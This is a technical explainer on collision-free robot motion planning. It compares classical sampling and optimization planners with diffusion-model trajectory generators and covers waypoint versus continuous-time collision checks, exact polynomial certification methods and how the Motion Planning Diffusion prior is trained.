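# Collision-free motion planning with diffusion models and the reliability of learned trajectory generators

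## Background on motion planning and diffusion models

Motion planning is the problem of finding a movement that takes a robot from one position to another without hitting anything. Robot arms, warehouse vehicles, drones and self-driving cars all depend on it. For about forty years, engineers have used algorithms that search for a path or improve a rough one. More recently, researchers have trained diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators, to produce whole movements from random noise. These planners learn from example movements, but some of the movements they produce hit obstacles even when none of the examples did. Understanding why, and judging the remedies, takes a little knowledge of older planning methods and the mathematics of diffusion.

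### The planning problem

A robot's configuration space is the space of all positions it can take, with one coordinate for each joint or other degree of freedom. A flat arm with a fixed shoulder and an elbow has a two-dimensional configuration space, with the shoulder angle along one axis and the elbow angle along the other, and a seven-joint arm has a seven-dimensional one. Each point in the space fixes the position of the whole arm, so a planner can treat the arm's motion as the motion of a single point. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, a review by Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki (2023), dates the idea to work by Lozano-Pérez around 1979.

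In exchange, the obstacles take on stranger shapes. Suppose a round post of radius 0.1 stands 0.8 from the shoulder. The upper link hits it at any shoulder angle within about 7 degrees of the post's direction, whatever the elbow angle, so the post appears on the map as a solid stripe from one edge to the other. Suppose instead that the forearm has to reach between two such posts, each 0.5 from the elbow, in directions 30 degrees apart. Each post blocks about 23 degrees of elbow angle, leaving a slot of 7 degrees, or 2 percent of a full turn, and the slot shifts as the shoulder moves. This slot is a narrow passage, a thin corridor of free configurations that every solution has to go through. In *Motion Planning Diffusion*, Carvalho, Le and colleagues (2024) plot the map for a two-link arm among a few circular obstacles, and it also has narrow passages, although the scene itself looks quite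 open.

A motion planning problem consists of the free part of configuration space, a start configuration in it and a goal region. A path is a continuous curve through the free part from start to goal. A trajectory assigns a time to each point of the path, and planners usually store it as a list of discrete points called waypoints. Orthey and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1980s proved the general problem NP-hard and found an exact algorithm, Canny's, but it takes time exponential in the problem's size, which is too slow for practical robots.

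Testing whether one configuration is collision-free takes little computation. The planner calculates from the joint angles where each link lies, then checks whether any link overlaps an obstacle. Planners repeat this check thousands of times, so they don't need to build the obstacles' images in configuration space.

A yes-or-no collision check doesn't show which way to move, so many methods use the signed distance d(x), which is the distance from a point x in the workspace to the nearest obstacle surface, negative inside the obstacle. In *CHOMP*, Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell precompute it on a grid. They mark each cell as occupied or empty, compute every cell's distance to the nearest occupied cell and to the nearest empty one, and subtract the second distance from the first. This takes time proportional to the number of cells. They then cover the robot with simple shapes such as spheres.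 If a sphere of radius r is centred at x, every point in it is at least d(x) − r from the nearest obstacle, so a sphere of radius 3 cm centred 4 cm from the table has at least 1 cm of clearance. Spheres that enclose the whole arm also enclose some space around it, so the check sometimes rejects a free position but, given an accurate grid, never accepts a colliding one. In their own arm experiments, Ratliff and colleagues used ten points along each link instead, which is faster but loses the guarantee that every collision is detected. The signed distance also has a usable gradient inside an obstacle, which points the way out.

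### Searching with random samples

One classical family of planners explores configuration space by sampling random configurations and connecting the collision-free ones. The probabilistic roadmap (PRM) samples many free configurations, tries to connect each to its nearest neighbours with short straight segments, and keeps the segments that pass the collision check. A planner can reuse the resulting graph for any number of start and goal pairs as long as the obstacles don't move.

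The rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, serves a single query. It grows a tree from the start configuration by repeating four operations:

1. Draw a random configuration from the whole space.
2. Find the tree's nearest vertex to it.
3. Step from that vertex toward the random configuration, by at most a fixed length.
4. Add the new point and its connecting segment to the tree if the segment is free.

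When the tree reaches the goal region, the branch leading there is the path. RRT-Connect grows two trees, one from the start and one from the goal, and keeps trying to join them, which is usually much faster.

These methods are probabilistically complete, meaning that if a solution exists, the planner's chance of finding it tends to one as computing time grows. Researchers long disputed the exact conditions under which RRT has this property. In *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation*, Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018) note that one variant in the original RRT paper lacks it, at least for robots whose dynamics restrict how they can move. For the purely geometric problem, they prove that the probability of failure after k rounds is at most a·e^(−bk), for some positive constants a and b, if some solution path keeps a fixed clearance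 from the obstacles.

The proof places balls of radius ν/5 along the solution path, with their centres ν/5 apart, where ν is the smallest of the clearance, the goal region's radius and the maximum step length. If the tree already has a vertex in one ball and the next random draw lands in the following ball, then by the triangle inequality the segment that RRT tries to add lies within the clearance, so it is collision-free. The tree therefore reaches the goal after at most one such draw per ball, and the probability of getting enough of these draws approaches 1 as the total number of draws grows.

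The length of run needed depends on clearance and dimension. Suppose the space is scaled to a unit cube, the path length is 1 and ν is 0.1. The path then takes about 50 steps from ball to ball, and a random draw hits a given ball about once in 800 tries in two dimensions and about once in 165 billion in seven. Actual RRTs do far better than this because the proof covers only one way for the tree to succeed, but they still depend on clearance and dimension, which is why narrow passages are the classic hard case. Many later samplers therefore draw more densely near obstacles or inside gaps.

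RRTs have two further limits that matter when comparing them with learned planners. If an RRT finds no path within ten seconds, one may still exist. The paths it does find tend to be jagged, so engineers normally smooth them and then need to check that the smoothed paths are still collision-free.

### Optimizing a trajectory

The other classical family starts from a complete trajectory, often a straight line in configuration space that may run through obstacles, and repeatedly adjusts it to lower a cost. CHOMP is the best-known early example. Its cost adds a smoothness term, built from squared velocities or accelerations, to an obstacle term that sums a penalty over points on the robot's body. The penalty is zero for a point farther than a margin ε from every obstacle, rises quadratically within the margin, and rises linearly with depth once the point is inside an obstacle. Each iteration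 uses the gradient of the total cost to move the waypoints toward lower cost.

An ordinary gradient step would kink the trajectory at the few waypoints too close to obstacles. CHOMP multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix that defines smoothness, which spreads a local correction over the whole trajectory. Ratliff and colleagues report that ordinary gradient descent could not move the arm clear of the obstacles in their tests.

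The weakness of the approach is that it can get stuck in a local minimum, a trajectory that still collides but that no small change improves. Thin obstacles such as table tops and doors make this more likely. When a straight-line initial trajectory passes through one, the gradient of the signed distance tends to push the part of the arm on one side back out and the part on the other side further through. Ratliff and colleagues addressed this for arms by ignoring every obstacle gradient beyond the first point of collision, counting from the base outward. With this change, CHOMP solved 99 of 105 household reaching problems from straight-line initial trajectories.

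That score is good, but it depends heavily on the scene. In a two-link example from Carvalho and colleagues, CHOMP starts from a straight line and never gets out of collision. When they run RRT-Connect first and give its path to CHOMP, the result is smooth and collision-free, and repeated runs find two quite different routes. *Using CHOMP Planner*, from the popular open-source planning package MoveIt, warns that the default settings will probably leave CHOMP in a local minimum when there are many obstacles. But starting from a sampling-based planner's path is not always better. On the problems CHOMP solved, Ratliff and colleagues got slightly lower final costs from straight lines than from RRT paths.

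TrajOpt, a later optimizer, is more robust. Schulman, Ho and colleagues (2013), in *Finding Locally Optimal, Collision-Free Trajectories with Sequential Convex Optimization*, replace the problem with a series of convex approximations, whose minima are easy to find. They penalize each collision with a hinge loss, which is zero when the robot is clear and grows with the overlap, and they increase the penalty's weight if collisions remain. They also check the motion between waypoints so that they don't miss thin obstacles there. In a two-page summary with the same title, Schulman, Lee and colleagues (2013) report that TrajOpt takes 100 to 200 milliseconds on a typical arm problem and solved more problems than any of the sampling-based planners they tried, each of which had ten seconds. Schulman (2013) reports in the software's release note that TrajOpt scored 204 out of 204 on a benchmark collection,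 and adds that it is especially reliable with several initial trajectories.

More iterations don't help an optimizer stuck in a local minimum. It needs a different starting trajectory, and a straight line provides only one. The journal version, *CHOMP* (2013), adds random perturbations using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, partly to obtain probabilistic completeness, though the original paper had already found that a randomized variant could remain stuck within practical time limits. A common approach is therefore to run a sampling-based planner first and then an optimizer, which works but can be slow in high dimensions. A robot that has already solved thousands of similar problems should be able to get its starting trajectories with less computation, which is the motivation for using learned models.

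### Denoising a trajectory

To a diffusion model a trajectory is just a long vector. With 64 waypoints and two joints it has 128 numbers, written here as x₀. (Some planners store the coefficients of a smooth curve in place of waypoints, and the mathematics stays the same.) Training relies on a fixed procedure that destroys the vector in N small steps. Step i shrinks the vector by a factor √(1 − βᵢ) and adds Gaussian noise of variance βᵢ, where the β's are small numbers chosen in advance. Write αᵢ = 1 − βᵢ, and let ᾱᵢ be the product of all the α's up to step i. Many Gaussian steps in a row amount to one larger Gaussian step, so there is a shortcut from the original to any noise level:

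xᵢ = √ᾱᵢ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε

Here ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The coefficient ᾱᵢ starts close to 1 and falls toward 0, so xᵢ contains less of the original trajectory and more noise. For example, when ᾱᵢ = 0.25, xᵢ is half the original trajectory plus 0.87 times the noise.

A neural network then learns to undo the damage. In each round of training the program picks an example x₀, a step i and a noise vector ε, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the network xᵢ and i. The network outputs an estimate ε̂(xᵢ, i) of the noise, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

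L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xᵢ, i)‖²

where E stands for the average over examples, steps and noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a book-length treatment, credit this standard form, known as DDPM, to work by Ho and colleagues in 2020. The loss has no term for obstacles. An error that shifts the elbow by half a degree costs the same whether it moves the forearm away from a table edge or into it.

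Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, x_N, and repeats one reverse step until it reaches x₀:

xᵢ₋₁ = (1/√αᵢ) · ( xᵢ − (1 − αᵢ)/√(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε̂(xᵢ, i) ) + σᵢ · z

The bracket removes a small share of the estimated noise, the factor in front undoes the shrinking, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. This noise is scaled by σᵢ, where σᵢ² = βᵢ(1 − ᾱᵢ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱᵢ), which is zero at the final step. The fresh noise reproduces the randomness of the true reverse process. In planning, Carvalho and colleagues scale it down because a large perturbation can push a collision-free trajectory back into an obstacle. Speed is also a concern because DDPM typically takes 1,000 steps, and each needs the result of the previous one, so they cannot run in parallel. Samplers that use only a subset of the steps are faster.

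At any point along the way one can ask where the process seems to be heading. Solving the noising formula for x₀, with the network's output in place of the true noise, gives the clean estimate:

x̂₀ = ( xᵢ − √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε̂(xᵢ, i) ) / √ᾱᵢ

A result from statistics called Tweedie's formula explains what this quantity is. Let p(xᵢ) be the probability density of noisy trajectories at step i, and ∇ log p(xᵢ) its score, the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. Tweedie's formula states that

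E[x₀ | xᵢ] = ( xᵢ + (1 − ᾱᵢ) · ∇ log p(xᵢ) ) / √ᾱᵢ

The left side is the average of all clean trajectories that could have produced xᵢ, weighted by how likely each is. A perfectly trained network outputs ε̂ = −√(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ∇ log p(xᵢ), which makes the two right-hand sides equal. The clean estimate is therefore an average, which can be a bad trajectory even if all the trajectories being averaged are good.

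A toy case shows how far the clean estimate can be from every training example. The trajectory is a single number, the sideways offset at which the robot passes an obstacle. Half the examples pass at +1 and half at −1, with the obstacle in between. The best possible clean estimate is then tanh(√ᾱᵢ · xᵢ/(1 − ᾱᵢ)). Early in denoising, at ᾱᵢ = 0.1 and xᵢ = 0.2, it equals 0.07, which is almost at the centre of the obstacle, where no example passes. Late in denoising, at ᾱᵢ = 0.9 and xᵢ = 0.8, it differs from 1 by less than a millionth. Lai and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms as blurry predictions at high noise. Several collision-avoidance methods evaluate the clean estimate during denoising, so their early evaluations use blurred trajectories of this kind.

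Flow matching, which Lai and colleagues credit to Lipman and colleagues (2022), trains a network to predict a velocity and generates samples by solving a differential equation that follows this velocity from noise to data. It is closely connected to diffusion when the starting noise is Gaussian, and motion planners use either method.

### Why planners took up diffusion

As in the toy case, problems with obstacles usually have several distinct solutions, and a network trained with squared error to map a problem directly to a trajectory returns something near their mean. Carvalho and colleagues describe the drawbacks of earlier alternatives. A library of past solutions grows without limit and adapts poorly to new starts and goals. A Gaussian distribution over trajectories has only one peak, while a mixture of Gaussians requires choosing the number of peaks and is hard to fit in high dimensions.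 Generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of generative model, can represent many routes in principle but often drop some of them or fail to train stably.

Diffusion models also use squared error, but they do not average all the routes together because each prediction averages only over clean trajectories compatible with the current noisy one. The random start and the noise added at each step move the sample toward one route, which then gets more weight in the next average, until only that route remains. Another random start may lead to the other route. This is useful for planning because a new obstacle that blocks one route may leave the other open, and because the samples give an optimizer the several different starting points it needs.

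Diffusion models are also attractive because each denoising step revises all the waypoints together. An RRT grows its branches one vertex at a time, without information about what lies beyond their tips, whereas denoising settles the overall shape of a sample early and its fine detail late. For a robot, this can mean settling which side of a shelf to pass on before the exact curve around it. The network can take the start and goal as inputs, so both influence the whole trajectory as it forms.

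The most important property for safety is that a planner can incorporate costs at sampling time, without retraining. Carvalho and colleagues treat the model's distribution over trajectories as a prior, which describes plausible motions before the current scene is considered, and multiply it by a factor that is small for high-cost trajectories. In practice, they add a gradient of the cost at each denoising step, much as CHOMP would, and use the signed distance to compute the cost of obstacles absent from the training data. They acknowledge that this can fail because, unlike an image model asked for a dog, which has seen many dogs in training, a planner in a rearranged room may need a trajectory through a region where its prior has almost no samples.

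## What it means for a trajectory to be collision-free

Two planners can both report that 95 percent of their trajectories are collision-free and mean quite different things by it. Papers use the word for at least four claims:

1. Every waypoint is clear of the obstacles in the planner's map.
2. The curve that joins the waypoints is clear of them at every instant.
3. The rollout, meaning the motion the robot makes when it executes the plan, is clear of them.
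4. The rollout is clear of the real objects around the robot.

If a curve is collision-free, its waypoints are too, but no other claim on the list implies the one before or after it. A robot that strays from its planned curve can hit something even if the curve is collision-free, and it may avoid a collision that following the curve would have caused.

Claims about waypoints are common in diffusion planning because the models usually produce waypoints. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026), for example, defines a trajectory as safe when the signed distance from the robot's position to every obstacle is nonnegative at each of T time steps. Such a claim depends on an accurate map and a robot model at least as large as the robot.

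A claim about the curve also covers the motion between waypoints, so it has to specify which curve the robot will follow. A robot can't turn a sharp corner without stopping, so controllers usually follow a smooth curve, which may leave the straight segments between waypoints near the corners. In *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth curves to collision-free RRT-Connect paths. The simplest fit cut across corners, so they tried several and kept the collision-free one with the lowest objective value. Timing matters too if anything else is moving, since two robots can share a crossing safely on one schedule and collide on another.

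A rollout depends on the controller and the robot's dynamics as well as the plan, so its result can differ greatly from the plan's. In a maze test by Amiri and colleagues, all ten of one diffusion planner's plans passed, but all ten rollouts failed. Simulators usually check rollouts at discrete time steps, so a rollout reported as collision-free may still include collisions between those steps.

The fourth claim is the one that matters to anyone standing near the robot, and it requires an accurate map. Amiri and colleagues also drove small wheeled robots around obstacles that existed only in software. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and none came within 6 cm of an obstacle. This is good evidence about the rollouts, but it doesn't test the map's accuracy, because virtual obstacles are exactly where the map puts them. Carvalho and colleagues placed boxes in front of a real arm and measured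 the boxes' positions with a marker-based system, so any measurement error would have shifted the obstacles in the planner's map.

People are harder to map because the planner needs to know where they will be. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) tested a real arm reaching into a shelf, with 30 trials per method in each setting. With stationary obstacles, the arm collided in 53 percent of trials when it executed plans from Diffuser, an early diffusion planner, without correcting them along the way. In another setting, where a person reached for a nearby object, Xue and colleagues' method did better than the alternatives. They attribute some of its remaining failures to imperfect predictions of the person's position.

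### Between the waypoints

Suppose a point robot has waypoints at 0 and 0.2 m along a line, and a wall occupies the space from 0.05 to 0.15 m. Both waypoints are 0.05 m from the wall, so they pass a collision check applied only to waypoints, but a robot moving straight between them goes through the wall. A collision cost evaluated only at the waypoints can cause this by pushing neighbouring waypoints out on opposite sides of an obstacle. CHOMP has this problem with thin obstacles.

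The signed distance at the two ends is enough for a simple test of the segment between them. If a point moves by s, its distance to the nearest obstacle changes by at most s. Let the segment run from p to q and have length L, and consider the point at distance s from p. Its clearance is at least d(p) − s, and also at least d(q) − (L − s). If the point touched an obstacle, neither bound could be positive, so s would be at least d(p) and L − s at least d(q). Adding these gives L ≥ d(p) + d(q). The segment is therefore clear whenever

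L < d(p) + d(q)

Each end of the segment is the centre of a ball that contains no obstacle, and when the test passes, the two balls together cover the segment. In the example, the clearances add up to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 m, which is less than the segment's length of 0.2 m, so the test doesn't certify the segment as collision-free.

Failing the test doesn't prove a collision. A robot that moves parallel to a wall at a distance of 5 cm has the same three numbers but doesn't collide. To distinguish the cases, the planner can halve the segment and test again. In the first case, the midpoint has a signed distance of −0.05 m, which reveals the collision. In the second, the midpoint's clearance is 0.05 m, so the two halves narrowly fail, but the four quarters pass. Smaller clearances require more pieces. A 1 m path that stays 1 mm from a surface needs more than 500, and halving never certifies a path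 that touches the surface.

The same argument works for a robot arm if L is the greatest distance that any point on the arm travels. Suppose a two-link arm reaches 1 m from the shoulder and has a 0.5 m forearm. If both joints turn by 0.05 radians, no point travels more than 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075 m, so a clearance of 4 cm at the start and end of the motion is enough to rule out a collision. *Continuous Collision Checking* (Lamiraux, 2019) applies the idea to intervals of time. For each pair of bodies, the method computes their distance at one moment and an upper bound on the speed of every point of one body relative to the other. If the bodies are 4 cm apart and the bound is 0.2 m/s, they can't touch within 0.2 seconds before or after that moment.

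Such speed bounds are often too loose. Amice, Werner and Tedrake (2023) point out in *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* that a loose bound makes it impossible to certify safe plans in tight spaces, where a certificate is arguably most useful.

### Denser checks, margins and robot models

The usual shortcut is to interpolate many configurations between waypoints and check each one. If the checks are closer together than the wall is thick, the robot can't pass through the wall undetected, but it can still clip a corner. On rounded obstacles, the error shrinks quickly as the checks get closer together. If a straight path enters and leaves a post of radius 0.1 m between two checks 2 cm apart, it cuts at most 0.5 mm into the post, and at 1 cm apart at most about 0.13 mm. Amiri and colleagues show that no finite number of checks is exact for polynomial trajectories in general, because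 for any finite list of check times, some polynomial is nonnegative at all of them and negative somewhere in between.

A safety margin can rule out collisions between checks. If every check requires a clearance of at least ε, and neighbouring checks are less than 2ε apart, then every piece passes the segment test. Checks 2 cm apart therefore need a margin of just over 1 cm.

The margin also has to cover errors in the distances. Carvalho and colleagues store the signed distance on a grid and look it up at the nearest grid point. With a 1 cm grid, that point can be 8.7 mm away, so the distance can be wrong by the same amount. Their collision cost includes a margin, but it only penalizes closeness, so the margin is guaranteed only if a later check enforces it.

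Some safety margins allow for differences between the planned trajectory and the robot's actual motion. Amiri and colleagues used wheeled robots with a radius of 5.5 cm, but their planner treated the radius as 13 cm, mainly to allow for tracking errors and for converting the plan into motions that wheels can make. This margin reduces the usable free space, since a robot 11 cm wide then needs a gap of 26 cm.

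The shape of the robot model matters as much as the margin. The enclosing spheres described earlier work well on an arm because many small ones can follow each link, but a single circle is a poor model of a car. A circle enclosing a car 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide needs a radius of 2.58 m. Two such cars side by side in lanes 3.5 m apart would count as colliding, because their centres are less than two radii (5.16 m) apart. For this reason, *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a method for diffusion planners that drive vehicles, uses a capsule, which is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a line segment. With a segment along each car's full length and a radius of 0.95 m, the capsules around the same two cars are 1.6 m apart.

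### Exact checks on polynomial curves

If a trajectory is a polynomial in time, a planner can check the whole curve exactly. GlobMP, the algorithm that Amiri and colleagues published in October 2026, is built on this fact. Let γ(t) be the robot's position, with time scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let c(t) be the centre of a round obstacle, which may move, and let r be the sum of the robot's and the obstacle's radii. Define

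g(t) = ‖γ(t) − c(t)‖² − r²

The robot avoids overlapping the obstacle exactly when g(t) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to 1. If γ is a polynomial of degree n and the obstacle stands still, g is a polynomial of degree at most 2n, so checking the whole trajectory means checking whether one polynomial is ever negative on that interval.

For example, let the robot move 0.2 m along a straight line past a post of radius 0.05 m, whose centre is 0.03 m to the side of the line's midpoint. Then

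g(t) = 0.04(t − ½)² − 0.0016

g is 0.0084 at both ends but negative between its roots at t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, so the robot is inside the post for the middle 40 percent of the motion. If the post's centre is 0.06 m to the side instead, the constant becomes +0.0011 and g is positive throughout.

For a polynomial of higher degree, a program can isolate the roots and check the sign between them. A quicker test is to express g as a weighted sum of Bernstein polynomials, which are never negative on the interval, and accept the curve if no weight is negative. This test rejects some safe curves. For example, the polynomial (2t − 1)² is never negative, but its weights are 1, −1 and 1. The smoothest route often just touches an obstacle, so that g touches zero partway through. Amiri and colleagues prove that the quick test always rejects such curves, even when g is rewritten at a higher degree.

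GlobMP searches for the smoothest curve that meets one condition of this kind for each obstacle. It measures smoothness by the integral of a squared derivative, such as acceleration. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step, which makes the curve smoother but may push it into an obstacle, and a correction step. For each violated condition, the correction step finds the polynomial nearest to g that is nonnegative on the whole interval, then adjusts the curve to bring g closer to that polynomial. The same method handles ellipsoids, flat walls that the robot must stay on one side of, and teams of robots, with one condition for each pair.

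The accompanying theorem covers a more careful version of the repair. At each iteration, this version puts a moving plane between the robot and each obstacle and requires the next curve to stay on the robot's side of every plane. Any such curve is collision-free, and finding the best one is a convex problem. If the starting curve is collision-free, every later curve is collision-free at every instant, and the cost never rises.

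The theorem also covers global optimality, which is much harder because of local minima. To get around them, the algorithm has to start from the cheapest collision-free curve on a sufficiently fine grid of possible curves, each made of N polynomial pieces. Let E* be the lowest cost of any collision-free curve, polynomial or not, and let μ be a tolerance for overlap with obstacles. For large enough N, the result overlaps no obstacle by more than μ (2μ for two robots) and costs at most

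E* + C·N^(−ρ)

where C is a constant for the problem and ρ is 1/2 if the cost penalizes velocity and 1 if it penalizes acceleration or a higher derivative. The cost therefore approaches the optimum as the tolerance shrinks and N grows.

The tolerance can be zero on instances that Amiri and colleagues call stable, meaning that enlarging every obstacle very slightly raises the optimal cost only very slightly. Two posts exactly one robot's width apart can make an instance unstable. The shortest route goes between them, but the slightest enlargement of the posts closes the gap and forces a detour.

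The theorem assumes that the start and goal are strictly clear of obstacles, that a solution exists, and that the planner is given the exact shape and motion of every obstacle. The theorem does not cover speed limits, although the algorithm can handle them.

The optimality result is also far from practical. A single degree-9 polynomial in the plane, with position and velocity fixed at both ends, has 12 free coefficients, and a grid with ten values for each contains a trillion curves. In their experiments, Amiri and colleagues start from heuristic guesses and use the simpler repair, so they do not claim that the best curves they find are optimal. Even so, in simulated tests with 2 to 200 disc-shaped robots among round obstacles, every run ended with a trajectory that was collision-free at every instant. The problems with the largest teams had 82,000 polynomial conditions and took 28 seconds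 on one GPU.

GlobMP's exact conditions suit robots that can be modelled as points or balls. The positions of an arm's links depend on sines and cosines of the joint angles, so their clearance isn't a polynomial in time even when the joint angles are polynomials. For a two-armed humanoid, Amiri and colleagues replaced these functions with linear approximations, so the guarantee for the hands holds only up to the approximation error.

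Amice and colleagues avoid the approximation with a change of coordinates. They describe each joint angle θ by τ = tan(θ/2), which gives

cos θ = (1 − τ²)/(1 + τ²) and sin θ = 2τ/(1 + τ²)

If every τ is a polynomial in time, the position of any point on the arm is a ratio of polynomials with a positive denominator. The method models links and obstacles as convex shapes and, for each link and obstacle, searches for a moving plane that keeps them apart. The conditions on this plane again require certain polynomials to be nonnegative on an interval. If the models of the arm and obstacles are correct, every trajectory the method certifies is collision-free, though it may fail to certify some safe trajectories.

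It certified a plan for two arms with twelve joints in just over a second on a laptop. It also distinguished a collision-free plan for reaching into a pair of shelves from one that differed by at most 20 mm and had slight collisions. A second per plan is too slow for checking hundreds of candidates but reasonable for checking the one the robot will execute.

A related approach certifies regions of configuration space as collision-free in advance, so any trajectory that stays inside them is safe. *Certified Polyhedral Decompositions of Collision-Free Configuration Space* (2023) includes an example in which two bodies are 0.3 mm apart, a gap too small for ordinary safety margins.

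### Collision-free and feasible

A trajectory can avoid every obstacle and still be impossible to execute. For example, a car can't follow a path that moves it sideways into a parking space, even if the space is empty. A feasible trajectory also stays within the robot's limits on joint angles, velocities and accelerations, and is consistent with its dynamics.

Some of these limits depend only on timing. If an arm follows a path in 5 seconds instead of 10, its velocities double and its accelerations quadruple, while its clearance from stationary obstacles stays the same. Carvalho and colleagues call a trajectory valid when it is collision-free and within the joint limits, and in their main simulated tests they allowed 10 seconds per motion so that velocity and acceleration would not be a concern. The fraction of valid trajectories in those tests therefore mostly measures collision avoidance,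 and would probably be lower if the arm had to move fast.

Dynamics constrain the order of the waypoints as well as their timing. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* expresses the dynamics as a rule that each state must follow from the previous state and a control input, such as a motor command. A diffusion planner that generates only positions has no such rule, so it may produce neighbouring waypoints that no command can connect. *PC-Diffuser* handles this with a path-tracking controller, which converts the waypoints into commands the vehicle can carry out. The vehicle's motion under those commands can differ from the waypoints, so that motion needs its own collision check.

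## What a diffusion planner learns from example trajectories

Training a diffusion planner produces a network that turns random noise into trajectories resembling its training examples. The distribution of these trajectories is the learned prior. If the examples show an arm reaching around a shelf, the prior gives high probability to motions that go around the shelf and little to motions that go through it. But the prior contains no model of the shelf, so it stays the same if someone moves the shelf.

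A conventional planner searches for a path through the current scene. RRT-Connect, for example, checks each new segment against the obstacles and discards those that collide. Sampling from a learned prior involves no collision check, so most diffusion planners combine the prior with a way to account for the scene, such as a cost for being near obstacles, a collision check on the finished samples, or an extra network input describing the obstacles.

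A prior over whole trajectories also differs from a policy, which maps the robot's latest observations to its next few actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained diffusion models to do this from camera images. The model generates a short sequence of actions, the robot executes part of it, and the model generates a new sequence from new images. With 10 denoising steps, generating each sequence took a tenth of a second on one graphics card. A policy can therefore respond when an object moves, but it never produces a complete route that a program could check in advance. It can also steer a robot into a dead end if its observations cover only the immediate surroundings. To prevent this, *LDP* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives its policy for wheeled robots a path through the whole map in addition to the local map around the robot.

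### From Diffuser to Motion Planning Diffusion

The idea of generating a whole trajectory as one diffusion sample came from reinforcement learning. Researchers often trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then used a trajectory optimizer to plan with its predictions. The optimizer tended to find plans that looked good only because the predictions were wrong. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, dropped the separate optimizer. Their model, Diffuser, denoises all the states and actions of a plan together, so generating a plausible trajectory and planning one become nearly the same operation.

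Diffuser stores a trajectory as a grid of numbers with one column per time step. Its network is a U-Net, a design common in image generation, with convolutions that run along the time axis. Each denoising step adjusts a column based on only nearby columns, and over many steps these local adjustments make the whole trajectory coherent. The program keeps the start and goal fixed by overwriting the first and last states with the required values after every denoising step. Image generators fill in a missing part of a picture in the same way, by holding the known pixels constant.

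Diffuser can also combine pieces of different examples. After training only on straight-line trajectories, it produced V-shaped ones. Combining pieces lets a model solve problems that none of its examples solve, but it can also lead to collisions. The combined path is collision-free if the pieces are collision-free and share a point, but if they only come close to each other, the path needs a link between them that may cross an obstacle.

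Carvalho and colleagues applied the approach to robot motion planning in 2023 with the first version of Motion Planning Diffusion (MPD). They left out the actions and kept joint positions and velocities, assuming that a controller would move the robot from one waypoint to the next. They also added the obstacle costs described earlier. The 2024 version replaces waypoints with smooth curves and accepts a target pose for the robot's hand as the goal. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) cites other successors to Diffuser that detect infeasible plans, plan at several levels of detail or stitch short trajectories into long ones. In motion planning, several groups have since made the scene an input to the network.

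### How MPD trains its prior

MPD's examples come from RRT-Connect, a classical planner. Carvalho and colleagues run it between random pairs of start and goal in a fixed scene, then shorten and smooth each path and keep a reversed copy as well. They prefer RRT-Connect to planners that find optimal paths because it is faster and its random search finds different routes. The data set has 10,000 paths for a point robot in the plane, 500,000 for a seven-joint arm in a warehouse scene, and a million for the same arm among spheres. Even a million paths cover the arm's possible configurations thinly, since 100 positions per joint make 100 trillion combinations for seven joints.

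They then fit a B-spline to each path. A B-spline is a smooth curve defined by a short list of control points:

q(s) = Σⱼ Bⱼ(s) · wⱼ

Here, s runs from 0 to 1 along the motion, and each control point wⱼ is a full set of joint angles. The functions Bⱼ(s) are fixed, smooth and bump-shaped. They are never negative and add up to 1, so every position on the curve is a weighted average of nearby control points. Moving one control point changes only the part of the curve near it. Carvalho and colleagues set the first three control points to the start position and make the last three equal to each other, which gives zero velocity and acceleration at both ends.

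In the warehouse scene, 22 control points describe a motion that would otherwise take 128 waypoints. With the start fixed and the last three points equal, the network generates 119 numbers instead of 896. The shorter description saves computing time and guarantees smoothness, but it doesn't seem to prevent collisions. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the control points with the same number of waypoints, the trajectories became less smooth and the other measures barely changed.

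Each position on a B-spline is an average of control points, so if every control point is within the joint limits, the whole curve is too. But the average of two configurations on either side of a post can lie inside the post, so collision-free control points don't guarantee a collision-free curve. Fitting a B-spline also changes the path slightly. Carvalho and colleagues chose the number of control points so that more than 99 percent of the fitted paths were collision-free, which allows up to 5,000 colliding examples among the 500,000 in the warehouse set. They accept this because MPD later applies a collision cost.

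The network learns to predict the noise in the control points, with the standard loss. Its inputs are the noisy control points, the denoising step and a context vector that holds the start position and the goal. A small network converts the context vector into scale factors and offsets for the U-Net's internal features. If the goal is a set of joint angles, the curve ends there exactly because the last control points are fixed. If the goal is a hand pose, the network has to generate the final joint angles. In the warehouse, the prior's valid trajectories missed the target pose by an average of 5.2 cm and 6.7 degrees.

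Carvalho and colleagues trained the network on only one trajectory for each pair of start and goal, but it generates several distinct routes for a new pair. They attribute this to generalization. A likely reason is that RRT-Connect produced different routes for similar problems.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

To see why the model has to represent several routes, suppose a round post of radius 0.3 stands on the straight line from start to goal. Every demonstration passes the post's centre at a distance of 0.5, a share p of them on the left and the rest on the right. An ordinary network that outputs a single trajectory has to choose one sideways offset y, counted as positive to the left. With squared error, the average loss is

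p(y − 0.5)² + (1 − p)(y + 0.5)²

which is smallest at y = 0.5(2p − 1). If the demonstrations are evenly split, y is 0 and the robot drives into the middle of the post. If 70 percent pass on the left, y is 0.2, which is still inside. The prediction clears the post only if more than 80 percent of the demonstrations pass on the same side, although every demonstration is collision-free.

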